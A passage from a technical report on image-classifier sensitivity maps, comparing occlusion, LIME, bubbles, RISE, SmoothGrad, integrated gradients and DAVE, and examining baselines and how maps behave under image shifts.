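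Occlusion measures the effect of a large change, so it can detect some evidence in flat regions where the gradient is zero. It still misses evidence when other evidence in the image is enough to maintain the score. In the three-pixel example, covering either of the first two pixels leaves the other, which keeps the score at 1. The occlusion map is therefore (0, 0, 0), the same as the gradient. A square large enough to cover both pixels would detect them, but would also blur the map. Occlusion requires running the network once for every position of the square, and Selvaraju and colleagues obtained similar maps from Grad-CAM with a small fraction of the computation.

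### LIME

Hiding several regions at once can reveal evidence that has a backup. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built this into a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For images it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make many copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out. Describe each copy by a list m, with mₛ = 1 if superpixel s is visible and 0 if it is grey.
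3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Fit a linear formula g(m) = b + Σ vₛmₛ to these probabilities, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

LIME fits the formula by minimising Σ π (f − g)², where f is the classifier's output and g is the formula's. The weight π = exp(−D²/σ²) decreases as the distance D between a copy and the photograph grows. LIME also limits the number of superpixels in the formula so that a person can understand it. In one image example, the limit is ten.

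If we treat each pixel in the three-pixel example as a superpixel and weight all eight possible masks equally, the coefficients are (½, ½, 0). The first two pixels now have nonzero coefficients because some masks hide both of them.

LIME can explain a decision only in terms of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of visible and hidden patches can express the rule. A linear formula may also fit the network badly even near the photograph, although the user can check for this by looking at the size of the remaining error.

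The choice of superpixels also affects the explanation. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared LIME's explanations under four segmentation algorithms on biological images. The regions marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. Quick-Shift, which LIME had relied on, agreed least with the regions a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. Agreement with a person doesn't show that a map is faithful to the classifier, but the variation is a problem in itself because changing the segmentation doesn't change the classifier.

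### Bubbles

Psychologists had been covering images at random for years before LIME. In the bubbles method, which Gosselin and Schyns developed around 2000, observers see an image through a few small, soft-edged holes in random places. If W is the pattern of holes on a trial, the map is

B = (sum of W over correct trials) / (sum of W over all trials).

Each point in B gives the proportion of correct answers when that point was visible.

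Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, applied the method to 45 students and ten faces. One group named the person, another judged whether the face was male or female, and a third judged whether it was expressive. The experimenters adjusted the number of holes until each person was right 75% of the time, which took an average of 33 holes for identity, 20 for sex and 15 for expression. They also divided each face into bands of coarse and fine detail and made separate holes in each band. In the finest band, people used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a face, mainly one eye to judge sex, and the mouth to judge expression.

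Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out what the map contains for a linear observer who has to tell apart two images s₀ and s₁. If w is the observer's template, the map is, up to two constants,

w × (s₁ − s₀), multiplied pixel by pixel and then blurred twice by the shape of a hole.

Where the two images are identical, the product is zero, so the map shows nothing there even if the observer gives that area a lot of weight. An ordinary classification image recovers all of w. We could calculate the bubbles map from w, but not the other way around.

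Murray and Gold also found that the holes changed how people did the task. Three observers viewed four discs, each with a wedge cut out, and judged whether the arrangement looked "fat" or "thin". When all the wedges faced the same way, people in earlier experiments with added noise had used a single disc. With bubbles, all three observers used two or three discs, apparently relying on whichever fragment was visible. When the wedges faced inwards, they created the illusion of a square. Classification images from the earlier experiments had shown that people used the empty gaps along the square's illusory edges. A bubbles map can't show this, because uncovering a blank area doesn't affect performance.

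### RISE

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, does for an image classifier what bubbles does for a person. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplied the photograph by random masks M₁ to M_N, with values near 1 where the image stays visible and near 0 where it turns black. They then averaged the masks, using the class scores as weights:

S(i) = (1 / (N × E[M])) Σ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖ(i),

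where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel and E[M] is the average value of a mask. For masks of zeros and ones, S(i) is the average class score among the masked images in which pixel i is visible. This is the bubbles formula with a graded score in place of "correct" and "incorrect", and with the expected sum of the masks in place of the actual sum.

To make a mask, RISE fills a small grid with random zeros and ones, smoothly enlarges it beyond the size of the photograph, and crops it at a random offset. The smooth edges avoid some misleading sharp borders, and the small grid reduces the number of masks needed. A 7 × 7 grid has 49 random values, whereas a separate value for each pixel in a 224 × 224 image would require 50,176. As with structured noise in face studies, using fewer values means losing detail.

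Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to explain why the network ResNet50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suspected that the training set contained few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "person" a score of 39%, based mostly on the bird on the left.

Only the differences between values in a RISE map are informative. In the three-pixel example, with each pixel visible half the time, the map is (1, 1, ¾). The third pixel has a high value even though it doesn't affect the classifier's score, because ¾ is the average score over all masks. Subtracting the average gives (¼, ¼, 0). With too few masks, chance differences can also make irrelevant areas look important.

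### How the maps relate to reverse correlation

Subtracting the average score from a RISE map leaves

S(i) − f̄ = cov(M(i), f) / E[M],

where cov(M(i), f) is the covariance, which measures how strongly the score rises and falls with the visibility of pixel i. Reverse correlation computes the same quantity for added noise. RISE is therefore reverse correlation with noise that multiplies one photograph instead of noise that the experimenter adds to it.

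Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved a closer connection for SmoothGrad. They compared it with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous values. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of hiding regions, and fits an ordinary linear regression without distance weights or a limit on the number of terms. If a is a random image drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean x and covariance matrix Σ, then with unlimited samples

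SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

The proof for SmoothGrad uses Stein's lemma, which equates the average gradient with this covariance. For C-LIME, the expression is the standard solution of a least-squares regression. The right-hand side is a classification image centred on x and corrected for correlations in the noise. With white noise, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ just means dividing by σ².

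So correlating noise with scores approaches the same map as averaging gradients, but doesn't require access to the network's weights. Signal clamping also produces this map, with a real photograph as the strong signal. The theorem doesn't cover LIME as people use it on images, with greyed-out superpixels and weighted copies, although LIME also regresses scores on random changes.

Agarwal and colleagues also showed that if the length of the gradient never exceeds G, moving the image by a distance r changes the ideal map by at most rG/(2σ). Doubling the noise therefore halves this limit.

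### How much gradients save

The two routes reach the map at very different speeds. Suppose we want an error of at most ε, with a probability of failure no greater than δ. For an input with d values, Agarwal and colleagues proved that these numbers of samples are enough:

SmoothGrad: n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ)
C-LIME: n ≥ C′ d ln(d/δ),

where C is a constant and C′ depends on the accuracy, the noise level and the image. Going from a 28 × 28 grey image to a 224 × 224 colour image multiplies d by 192. With δ = 5% and everything else fixed, the first bound grows by a factor of about 1.5 and the second by a factor of about 300.

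This is because each backward pass returns d numbers, one for every pixel value, while each class score is a single number that has to provide information about all d of them. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, the second bound matches the earlier result that reverse correlation needs a number of trials proportional to d.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer samples. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave similar answers after about 100 samples, but the real data sets were tables with 11 and 15 columns, on company bankruptcies and online shopping. This result can't carry over directly to photographs, because for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the regression in C-LIME has no unique solution with fewer than 150,529 samples. Masking methods avoid this problem by measuring a few dozen or a few hundred regions instead of individual pixels.

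### Choosing a baseline

Every masking method must replace the pixels it hides with something, and integrated gradients needs a starting image. The effect of this choice of baseline is easiest to see in the linear cat classifier from the start of the report. For a linear classifier, integrated gradients scores each pixel as its weight times its difference from the baseline, and occluding one pixel at a time gives the same scores.

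| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 56 | 231 | 24 | 2 |
| Gradient | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution, black baseline (0) | 11.2 | −115.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Contribution, grey baseline (128) | −14.4 | −51.5 | −10.4 | −252.0 |
| Contribution, white baseline (255) | −39.8 | 12.0 | −23.1 | −506.0 |

When the comparison image is black, the second pixel is the main reason for the low cat score, and when it is grey, the main reason is the fourth pixel. When it is white, the second pixel counts in favour of "cat", because a white pixel there would have lowered the score slightly more. All three rows are correct, but each explains how the photograph's score differs from that of a different image. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad don't require choosing a comparison colour, because they compare the photograph only with nearby versions of itself.

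Preprocessing can also hide the choice of baseline. Many programs subtract the average training image from each image before passing it to the network. A zero then stands for an average colour, usually a dull grey, not black. Two people who both "set the hidden pixels to zero" may therefore be using different baselines.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. A low score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and the map would then include traces of that picture. They prefer a black image to random noise, though both meet these conditions, because black shows edges more cleanly.

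Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 methods that hide parts of an input. Some of the image methods replace the hidden region with zeros or another fixed value, some blur it, and some extend the surrounding pixels into it. Others average the score over many plausible fillings. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove information consistently with the rules of probability is to draw the fillings from the distribution of what could appear there given the visible part. This requires a good model of natural images. It also means that if the rest of a car makes a wheel almost certain, nearly every filling will contain a wheel, and hiding the real one will barely change the score. The map would then show how much information the wheel adds to the rest of the picture, not how strongly the network responds to wheels.

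### Unnatural masked images

A photograph with a grey square or black patches is unlike most training images, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because it lacks evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about tests that alter pixels, and it applies equally to maps made by altering pixels. The mask can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the visible part of an image is an oval on a plain background, the classifier may report a balloon.

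Blurring avoids hard edges but hides less. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Training also affects how serious the problem is. Simonyan and colleagues blanked out random parts of their training images, so images with holes were not entirely new to their network.

Murray and Gold proposed a gentler mask for experiments with people, which might also suit networks. The experimenter would multiply each pixel by a random number close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, instead of hiding most of the image. The whole image stays visible and natural, and for a linear observer the map contains the same information as a bubbles map. For a deep network, however, saturation is again a problem with such weak changes. The covariance between the score and the noise at pixel i becomes approximately proportional to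 xᵢ times the gradient, which is zero when the score is flat. Strong masks can move the image out of a flat region that weak masks may never leave, but they make the image unnatural.

Integrated gradients has a mild form of the same problem, since its path includes very dark versions of the photograph. Faithfulness tests address whether a particular map describes the network or only its reaction to odd inputs.

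### Where, but not what

As with the snow behind the wolf, the map for "cow" shows where the evidence is but not which property of the black sheep mattered. Finer maps can narrow down the possible properties. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions had positive values and the interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network responds to the boundary. However, this interpretation is based on one image, and another photograph might give a different result.

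The maps also don't show how pieces of evidence combine. Three rules illustrate this for an image whose first two pixels both have the value 1. Under the first rule, either pixel is enough for the full score; under the second, each supplies half; under the third, both are required. The table gives the value each method assigns to each of the two pixels, using a black baseline and, for LIME, equal weights on all masks.

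| Rule | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Half each: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Both needed: the larger of x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Integrated gradients and LIME find the evidence under every rule, but their results do not distinguish the rules. In this example, the gradient and occlusion distinguish the rules but miss the evidence entirely under the first one. Using two methods together is therefore more informative than choosing the best-looking map. In a real photograph, if a region has a high value from integrated gradients but a low one from occlusion, another region may be able to substitute for it. The experimenter can check this by covering both regions.

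If we average the maps from many photographs pixel by pixel, wheels in different places blur together, just as shifted templates did. To answer the question for the whole class, we first have to line up the highlighted regions or group them by appearance, which requires some idea of what they have in common.

### Network maps as hypotheses about human vision

Most of the methods in current use are older ones. In 2025, Muzellec and colleagues compared 12 ways of making maps on 11 networks, using established techniques such as gradient maps, integrated gradients and occlusion. The 12 included noise-averaged versions, like SmoothGrad, of three of the techniques. Maps made by different methods on the same network differed far more than maps made by the same method on separately trained copies of that network.

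To choose between methods, they checked whether the same images were easy or hard for two networks when only the pixels ranked highest in a map were visible. Agreement was highest for noise-averaged gradient maps, with an average correlation of 0.73, and lowest for deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, at 0.66. The gap is small, so the ranking is only limited evidence that noise-averaged maps are best.

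They used the same procedure to study people, whose gradients nobody can compute. In the main test, 56 people saw masked versions of 40 photographs for a tenth of a second each and chose between two objects. The masks came from noise-averaged gradient maps of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network whose errors resembled human errors. With only 5% of the pixels visible, people were right 84% of the time, and they were more accurate with these masks than with masks from the bubbles method, which take far more trials to produce.

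Accuracy alone would be a poor test of whether the masks kept what people normally use. When people saw the object without its background, they were right 93% of the time, but the images they found hard were often not the ones they found hard as full photographs. The correlation in difficulty was 0.38, compared with 0.56 in one of the bubbles conditions. The network masks did somewhat better than bubbles on this measure too, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

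Muzellec and colleagues then tested two macaques. Masks from the best method were again better than masks from the worst at predicting which full photographs the animals found hard. The same was true when object identity was read out from nerve cells in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

These results make network maps an easy source of hypotheses about where in an image people get their information. They do not yet establish that people and networks use the same features in those places. If a mask follows the outline of a dog, people could recognise the dog from the shape of the visible area alone, much as a classifier takes an oval for a balloon. Researchers could measure how much the outline contributes by showing people the same masks filled with plain grey on a different background.

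## How sensitivity maps behave when the image is shifted

Translation invariance flattens an average template but not the map of a single photograph. If an object moves and the class score stays the same, the map should move with the object. Researchers can check whether it does even when nobody knows the correct map.

### Why gradient maps move with the image

Suppose that f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives, by the chain rule,

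Tᵀ ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x).

A circular shift T only rearranges the pixels, so its transpose Tᵀ is the opposite shift. Applying T to both sides leaves

∇f(Tx) = T ∇f(x).

The gradient map of an invariant classifier is therefore equivariant. In the four-pixel ring, for example, the gradient moved one place each time the bright pixel did.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove this for every transformation that preserves lengths and angles in the space of images, including mirror images and quarter turns. If such a transformation leaves the score unchanged, the sensitivity map transforms in the same way as the image. The result doesn't cover brightness scaling, which changes lengths. If doubling all pixel values leaves the score unchanged, then ∇f(2x) = ½∇f(x), so the gradient keeps its pattern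 but halves in size.

On average, SmoothGrad also follows the rule that the map moves with the image, because shifted white noise is as likely as the original noise. With 50 random copies, it follows the rule only roughly. Grad-CAM on a grid of 16-pixel cells can move its map only by whole cells, so it cannot exactly follow a five-pixel shift. LIME's map can move with the image only if its superpixels do, which depends on the segmentation program, not the classifier.

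### Baselines that depend on position

For integrated gradients, the map of the shifted image is

IG(Tx) = (Tx − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + α(Tx − x′)) dα.

If shifting the baseline x′ does not change it, we can replace x′ with Tx′. Both factors are then shifted versions of the originals, so IG(Tx) = T IG(x). Only a baseline of one uniform colour is unchanged by every circular shift.

The ring detector, which scores the sharpest drop from one pixel to the next, shows what happens otherwise. It gives all four images below a class score of 3.

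| Image | Map with baseline 0 0 0 0 | Map with baseline 3 0 0 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 3 0 0 | 0 3 0 0 | −1 1 0 0 |
| 0 0 3 0 | 0 0 3 0 | −1.5 0 1.5 0 |
| 0 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 3 | −1 0 0 1 |

With the black baseline, the map follows the bright pixel. With the other baseline, the map is zero everywhere when the image matches the baseline. Otherwise, it has a negative value that stays at the first pixel.

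As with the baselines in the cat example, the maps in the last column are correct, but they describe a comparison with one particular image. A reader could easily mistake the effect of that image's bright pixel for a preference of the classifier.

A non-uniform baseline also works if it shifts with the photograph. A blurred copy of the photograph does this, as long as the blur is the same at every position, and the derivation then uses Tx′ from the start. The average training photograph doesn't shift with the input, so it works only if it is uniform.

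### Scoring the consistency of explanations

Crabbé and van der Schaar turned the rule into two scores. Let e(x) be an explanation of the classifier's output for x, and let s measure how similar two explanations are. Over a set G of transformations, they define

invariance = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(Tx), e(x)),
equivariance = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(Tx), T e(x)),

where |G| is the number of transformations. For maps, s is the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels divided by the lengths of the two maps. It equals 1 when the maps have the same pattern, whatever their overall size. In the last column of the ring table, shifting the second map one place gives 0 −1 1 0, while the third map is −1.5 0 1.5 0. Their similarity is 0.5.

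Sensitivity maps should be equivariant. Invariance is the right requirement for explanations without positions, such as a list of influential training images or of concepts present in the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved the following guarantees for classifiers that are exactly invariant:

| Type of explanation | Computed from | Required property | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map | Gradients along a path from a baseline | Equivariance | If the baseline is invariant and the transformation only rearranges pixels |
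| Sensitivity map | Replacing pixels with baseline values | Equivariance | Under the same conditions |
| Influential training images | The training loss | Invariance | Always |
| Influential training images | Activity in an internal layer | Invariance | If that layer is invariant |
| Concepts | Activity in an internal layer | Invariance | If that layer is invariant |

To test the guarantees on images, they trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST. Its convolutions wrapped around the image edges, its feature maps were not downsampled, and it ended in global average pooling, so shifting an image did not change its predictions. They added a black border to 500 test images to keep the clothing in the frame, then applied 100 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts.

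The results agreed with the theory. Two methods with random baselines, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, failed. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the image and a baseline, and feature permutation replaces pixel values with values from other images. In five examples of the failure, Gradient SHAP's maps for the original and shifted images had similarities between 0.06 and 0.21 after alignment. Concept detectors gave consistent results when applied to the network's activity after global pooling, but not when applied to its activity before pooling.

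The rotation experiments used networks whose design favours invariance to rotations and flips but doesn't enforce it. The tests included only quarter turns and flips, because rotating an image by 45° requires estimating new pixel values. On photographs from outside the training collection, average equivariance was 0.87 for integrated gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. DeepLift is related to integrated gradients and compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline.

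A map's equivariance is related to its stability under small disturbances, but neither measure can replace the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared equivariance with an existing measure of how much a map can change when each input value changes by up to 0.02. On heartbeat recordings, maps that were more sensitive to these disturbances tended to be less equivariant, with correlations from −0.23 to −0.62 depending on the method.

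### Why real networks are only approximately invariant

Most convolutional networks progressively shrink their feature maps to save computation. A pooling or convolutional layer with a stride of two moves its window two positions at a time, so its output is half as wide. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a row of eight values and a layer that takes the maximum of each successive pair to show how this stride breaks shift equivariance.

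| | Original row | Row shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Maximum of each pair | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Average of the maxima | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maxima blurred before subsampling | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |
| Average after blurring | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Max pooling with a stride of two is equivalent to computing the maximum at every position and then discarding every other result. The shift changes which results are kept, and global pooling cannot correct this because the two averages already differ. Signal engineers call this aliasing. Samples taken too far apart cannot represent fine detail correctly, so engineers blur a signal before subsampling it. In the example, blurring makes the two averages equal again.

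Without blurring, a layer with a stride of two is exactly equivariant only for shifts by an even number of pixels. Each additional such layer doubles the required step. The network that Zhang trained on CIFAR-10 has five, so its step is 32 pixels, the full width of the image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives a step of 60 pixels for InceptionResNetV2. Although that network ends in global average pooling, it is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

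Shifting an ImageNet photograph by a single pixel can change a network's top prediction. This happened in up to 30% of cases for photographs shrunk and placed on a black background. For photographs cropped as they were in the networks' training, it happened in 5% of cases with one version of VGG16 and 14% with one version of ResNet50.

Blurring makes predictions more stable under shifts, but it doesn't restore exact invariance. Zhang's CIFAR-10 network gave two randomly shifted copies of the same image the same label 88.1% of the time, and the strongest blur raised this to 98.1%. On ImageNet, blurring improved ResNet50's consistency by at most 2.1 percentage points. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions in networks with blurring when the photographs were shrunk and placed on a black background.

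They trace the remaining problem to the nonlinear steps. In their example, blurring and subsampling a single bright pixel gives 0 4 4 0 in one position and 1 6 1 0 in the next. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* changes the subsampling step so that blurring is no longer strictly necessary for invariance. The simplest remedy is to avoid subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and found it perfectly invariant, with about the same accuracy as an ordinary one. However, this approach requires too much computation to be practical for large images.

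Image borders are a separate source of error. Most networks surround the image with zeros so that filters can operate at the edge. On a uniformly grey row, the filter (−1, 1) then produces a response at the left border and none further in. Deeper layers can use that response to compute an object's distance from the edge, which is how the networks that Kayhan and van Gemert studied get information about position. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) joins opposite edges of the image in some of its tests, as Zhang did on CIFAR-10, to separate this effect from that of subsampling.

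Some networks, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, also lose shift invariance at the end because they flatten the last feature maps into one list instead of pooling them, so each location has its own weights.

Vision transformers have a coarser version of the stride problem. A shift of one pixel changes the content of every 16 × 16 patch, since each patch loses one column of pixels and gains another. A shift of 16 pixels keeps patches intact, except at the border, but gives each one a different position code.

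### Invariance learned from examples

Training on shifted images partly compensates for this. In Zhang's unblurred CIFAR-10 network, it raised the agreement between shifted copies from 88.1% to 96.6%.

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) looked for the same effect inside networks. They shifted an image, recorded a layer's feature maps, and correlated them with shifted versions of the original maps. They avoided cosine similarity because it rises with a layer's average activity, which would have made layers hard to compare.

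Training on random crops made the middle and late layers more equivariant, while horizontal flips had no clear effect. Networks with fewer channels learned more equivariant features in their intermediate layers, which Bruintjes and colleagues attributed to the need to represent images more compactly. Convolutional networks were more equivariant in those layers than vision transformers. Across six ImageNet networks, the more equivariant ones tended to be more accurate, but six networks are too few to confirm the pattern.

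A network trained on shifted photographs may still be sensitive to shifts in images unlike them. Azulay and Weiss compared each test photograph with its ten closest matches in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for photographs with close matches, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for unusual ones. ImageNet contributes to this problem because its photographers favoured certain compositions. Nearly all its photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the centre.

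Many sensitivity-map methods use unusual images. The proof for integrated gradients requires the classifier to be invariant to shifts along the whole path from the baseline, which includes very dark versions of the photograph. A masking method likewise requires invariance for photographs with pieces missing. A network could give the same output for a photograph and its shifted copy but different outputs when both are darkened or masked.

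It also weakens one explanation for the unreadable maps that Borji and Lin obtained from CIFAR-10. The shift tolerance their network had learned from photographs may not have extended to white noise.

### Nearly invariant scores with inconsistent gradients

Crabbé and van der Schaar followed a network during training and found that its predictions remained almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. They saw a similar discrepancy in networks with flattened final layers. Training on shifted images made the predictions nearly invariant, but the sensitivity maps were still much less consistent than the predictions.

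This is possible because two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes. For example, we can add 0.01 × sin(500x₁) to a perfectly invariant score, where x₁ is the brightness of the top-left pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra term changes the score by at most 0.01, so shifting an image changes the new score by at most 0.02. But the term can change the gradient at that pixel by as much as 5. The gradient map may then have a bright spot in the corner that stays there when the object moves.

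Averaging the gradient over noise would remove this particular spot, because the slopes of such a rapid ripple cancel out. Occlusion wouldn't magnify the ripple either, but an error of 0.02 could still exceed the real effect of hiding one pixel. Consistent predictions don't guarantee consistent maps, so an experimenter has to test the maps themselves.

### Averaging over transformations

Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose a remedy for explanations that should be invariant but aren't. It averages the explanation over all the transformations:

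e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(Tx).

Averaging a concept detector's answers over every shift of an input gives the same result if the input is shifted first, because shifting only reorders the terms. In tests on concept detectors for heartbeats and clothing, the answers became steadily more consistent as the average included more shifts, and perfectly consistent when it included all of them.

Applied directly to a sensitivity map, this formula would smear the map over every position, much as reverse correlation does to a template. The average has to undo each shift first:

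e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ T⁻¹ e(Tx).

If G contains every circular shift, this average is exactly equivariant. If the original map already shifted with the image, all the terms are equal and averaging leaves the map unchanged.

Averaging guarantees consistent explanations even when the classifier depends on position, and so hides that dependence. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore recommend it only for invariant classifiers. They describe the result as an explanation of a group of equivalent images, not a corrected explanation of one image.

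### DAVE

DAVE (distribution-aware attribution via ViT gradient decomposition) applies this kind of average to vision transformers (ViTs). Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) designed it to remove the grid-like patterns that patches leave in gradient maps. It works in four steps.

1. **Keep only part of the gradient.** Apart from a constant, each layer of a transformer multiplies its input X by weights L(X) that themselves depend on X. Its derivative therefore has two parts, one for the multiplication and one for the change in the weights. DAVE keeps the first and discards the second by treating attention weights and similar quantities as constants during the backward pass.
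2. **Transform the image and undo the transformation on the map.** Each sample uses a random rotation of up to 20°, a shift of up to a tenth of the image in each direction and, half the time, a mirror image.
3. **Add noise.** Each sample also contains Gaussian noise. For ordinary transformers, the strength varies from none to a mixture in which the photograph has half its normal contrast.
4. **Average and multiply.** DAVE averages the realigned maps, usually over 50 samples, and multiplies the result by the image pixel by pixel.

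In symbols,

DAVE(x) = x ⊙ E[τ⁻¹ W(τ(x + ε))],

where W is the map from the first step, τ a random transformation and ε the noise.

The first step can even change the sign of a value. Some transformers use the function x·φ(x), where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −2 its slope is −0.09, so a small increase in x lowers the output. The multiplier φ(−2) is +0.12, and multiplying it by −2 gives the output, −0.24. DAVE uses the multiplier, so it describes how the layer produced its output rather than how the output would respond to a small change.

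The second step removes the patch pattern because the grid stays fixed to the frame while the photograph moves, so realigning the maps lines up the object but puts the grid in a different place each time. For a 224-pixel image, shifts of up to 22 pixels either way are enough to spread the lines of a 16-pixel grid evenly.

Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on 500 grids, each made of four ImageNet photographs from different classes. For each class, they measured what percentage of the map's positive values fell on that class's photograph. A map that spread its values evenly would score 25%.

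| Transformer | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Best other method | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 39.9 | 34.3 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| DeiT-B | 36.1 | 30.2 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| DeiT-III-B | 31.7 | 31.5 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| DINO | 37.0 | 33.1 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

The best other methods were designed for transformers. A second test measured the share of positive values inside a box around the object. DAVE led on three of the four networks but scored 78.6% on ViT-B, against 80.8% for the best competitor. When the researchers deleted pixels from least to most important according to each map, the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE.

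These results show that DAVE's maps separate classes and fit objects well. They are less direct evidence of how the maps behave under shifts, because Wróbel and colleagues used example images to illustrate consistency and did not report an equivariance score. A local average is also only approximately equivariant, because transforming a shifted image does not produce quite the same set of images as transforming the original.

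If the transformer's score depends on where an edge falls within a patch, the patch pattern in a plain gradient map correctly shows that dependence. DAVE shows the evidence that survives small movements, which is usually what people want to know about an object. Someone investigating why a one-pixel shift changed a prediction would need the part that DAVE removes.

### Training a classifier to give consistent maps

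DAVE changes the map and leaves the network as it is. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues instead changed the network to make it rely on corresponding regions before and after a transformation.

Their training signal comes from LIMA, a search method that needs no gradients. LIMA divides a photograph into regions, 16 in this case, and starts from a black image. At each step, it reveals the region that most improves a combined measure of how well the visible part supports the class and how little the hidden part does. The search stops when the class score reaches 0.7 and returns an ordered list of regions.

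The researchers then mirrored the photograph and the list. They adjusted the network so that, at each step, the mirrored region would beat the other candidates, and so that the complete list would again reach the threshold. An ordinary classification loss preserved accuracy. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly and confidently from a small enough area.

Stability here is the overlap between the regions LIMA selected before and after mirroring, with a penalty when the regions covered most of the image. On 100 ImageNet classes, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points for both.

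The relative improvement is large, but 0.27 is still far from the perfect overlap of 1. LIMA was also used for both training and testing, which favours the new method. Two earlier training methods that align gradient-based maps had stability of 0.14 and 0.13 on the smaller transformer, no better than the untreated network, perhaps partly because they had not been trained on LIMA maps.

More consistent maps did not make the classifiers much more tolerant of shifts. Jiao and colleagues imitated shifts by cropping photographs in different places. Accuracy on these crops went from 72.58% to 72.61% for ResNet-50 and from 78.07% to 77.94% for ConvNeXt-B. Accuracy under changes of scale improved more clearly, by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Since the training used mirror images, training on shifted photographs might still help more with shifts.

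Jiao and colleagues stress that two maps can agree even when the network uses different evidence. A training method that rewards agreement could succeed by making the maps less informative, so they chose a search that tests how each region affects the output.

### Maps that shift correctly and are still wrong

A map can pass every test of equivariance without describing the classifier. An edge detector is a convolution, so its output moves exactly with the image if the image wraps around at its borders. It would score 1 as an explanation of any classifier, even though it doesn't use the classifier. A uniform grey map also scores 1, and so does a gradient map with all its signs reversed. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore present their scores as one criterion among several.

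Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but only if the classifier is exactly invariant. The dependence on position must then come from the baseline or another part of the method. If the classifier is only nearly invariant, an inconsistent map may be accurate. For example, a network with strides can rely on one detail of a wheel when the wheel falls on an even pixel and on another detail when it falls on an odd one, so an accurate map would also change.

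The practical order is to measure how much the class score changes when the image is shifted, then compare the maps, and then test whether the maps depend on the classifier. Randomising the network's weights identifies an edge detector, because its map stays the same.

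## Testing whether a sensitivity map is faithful

Nobody knows the correct sensitivity map for a real network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They scramble the network's weights, re-encode the input, delete the pixels that a map ranks highest, or plant a flaw whose location they know. The same map can do well in one test and badly in another, and most of the tests face serious objections.

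### Randomising the weights

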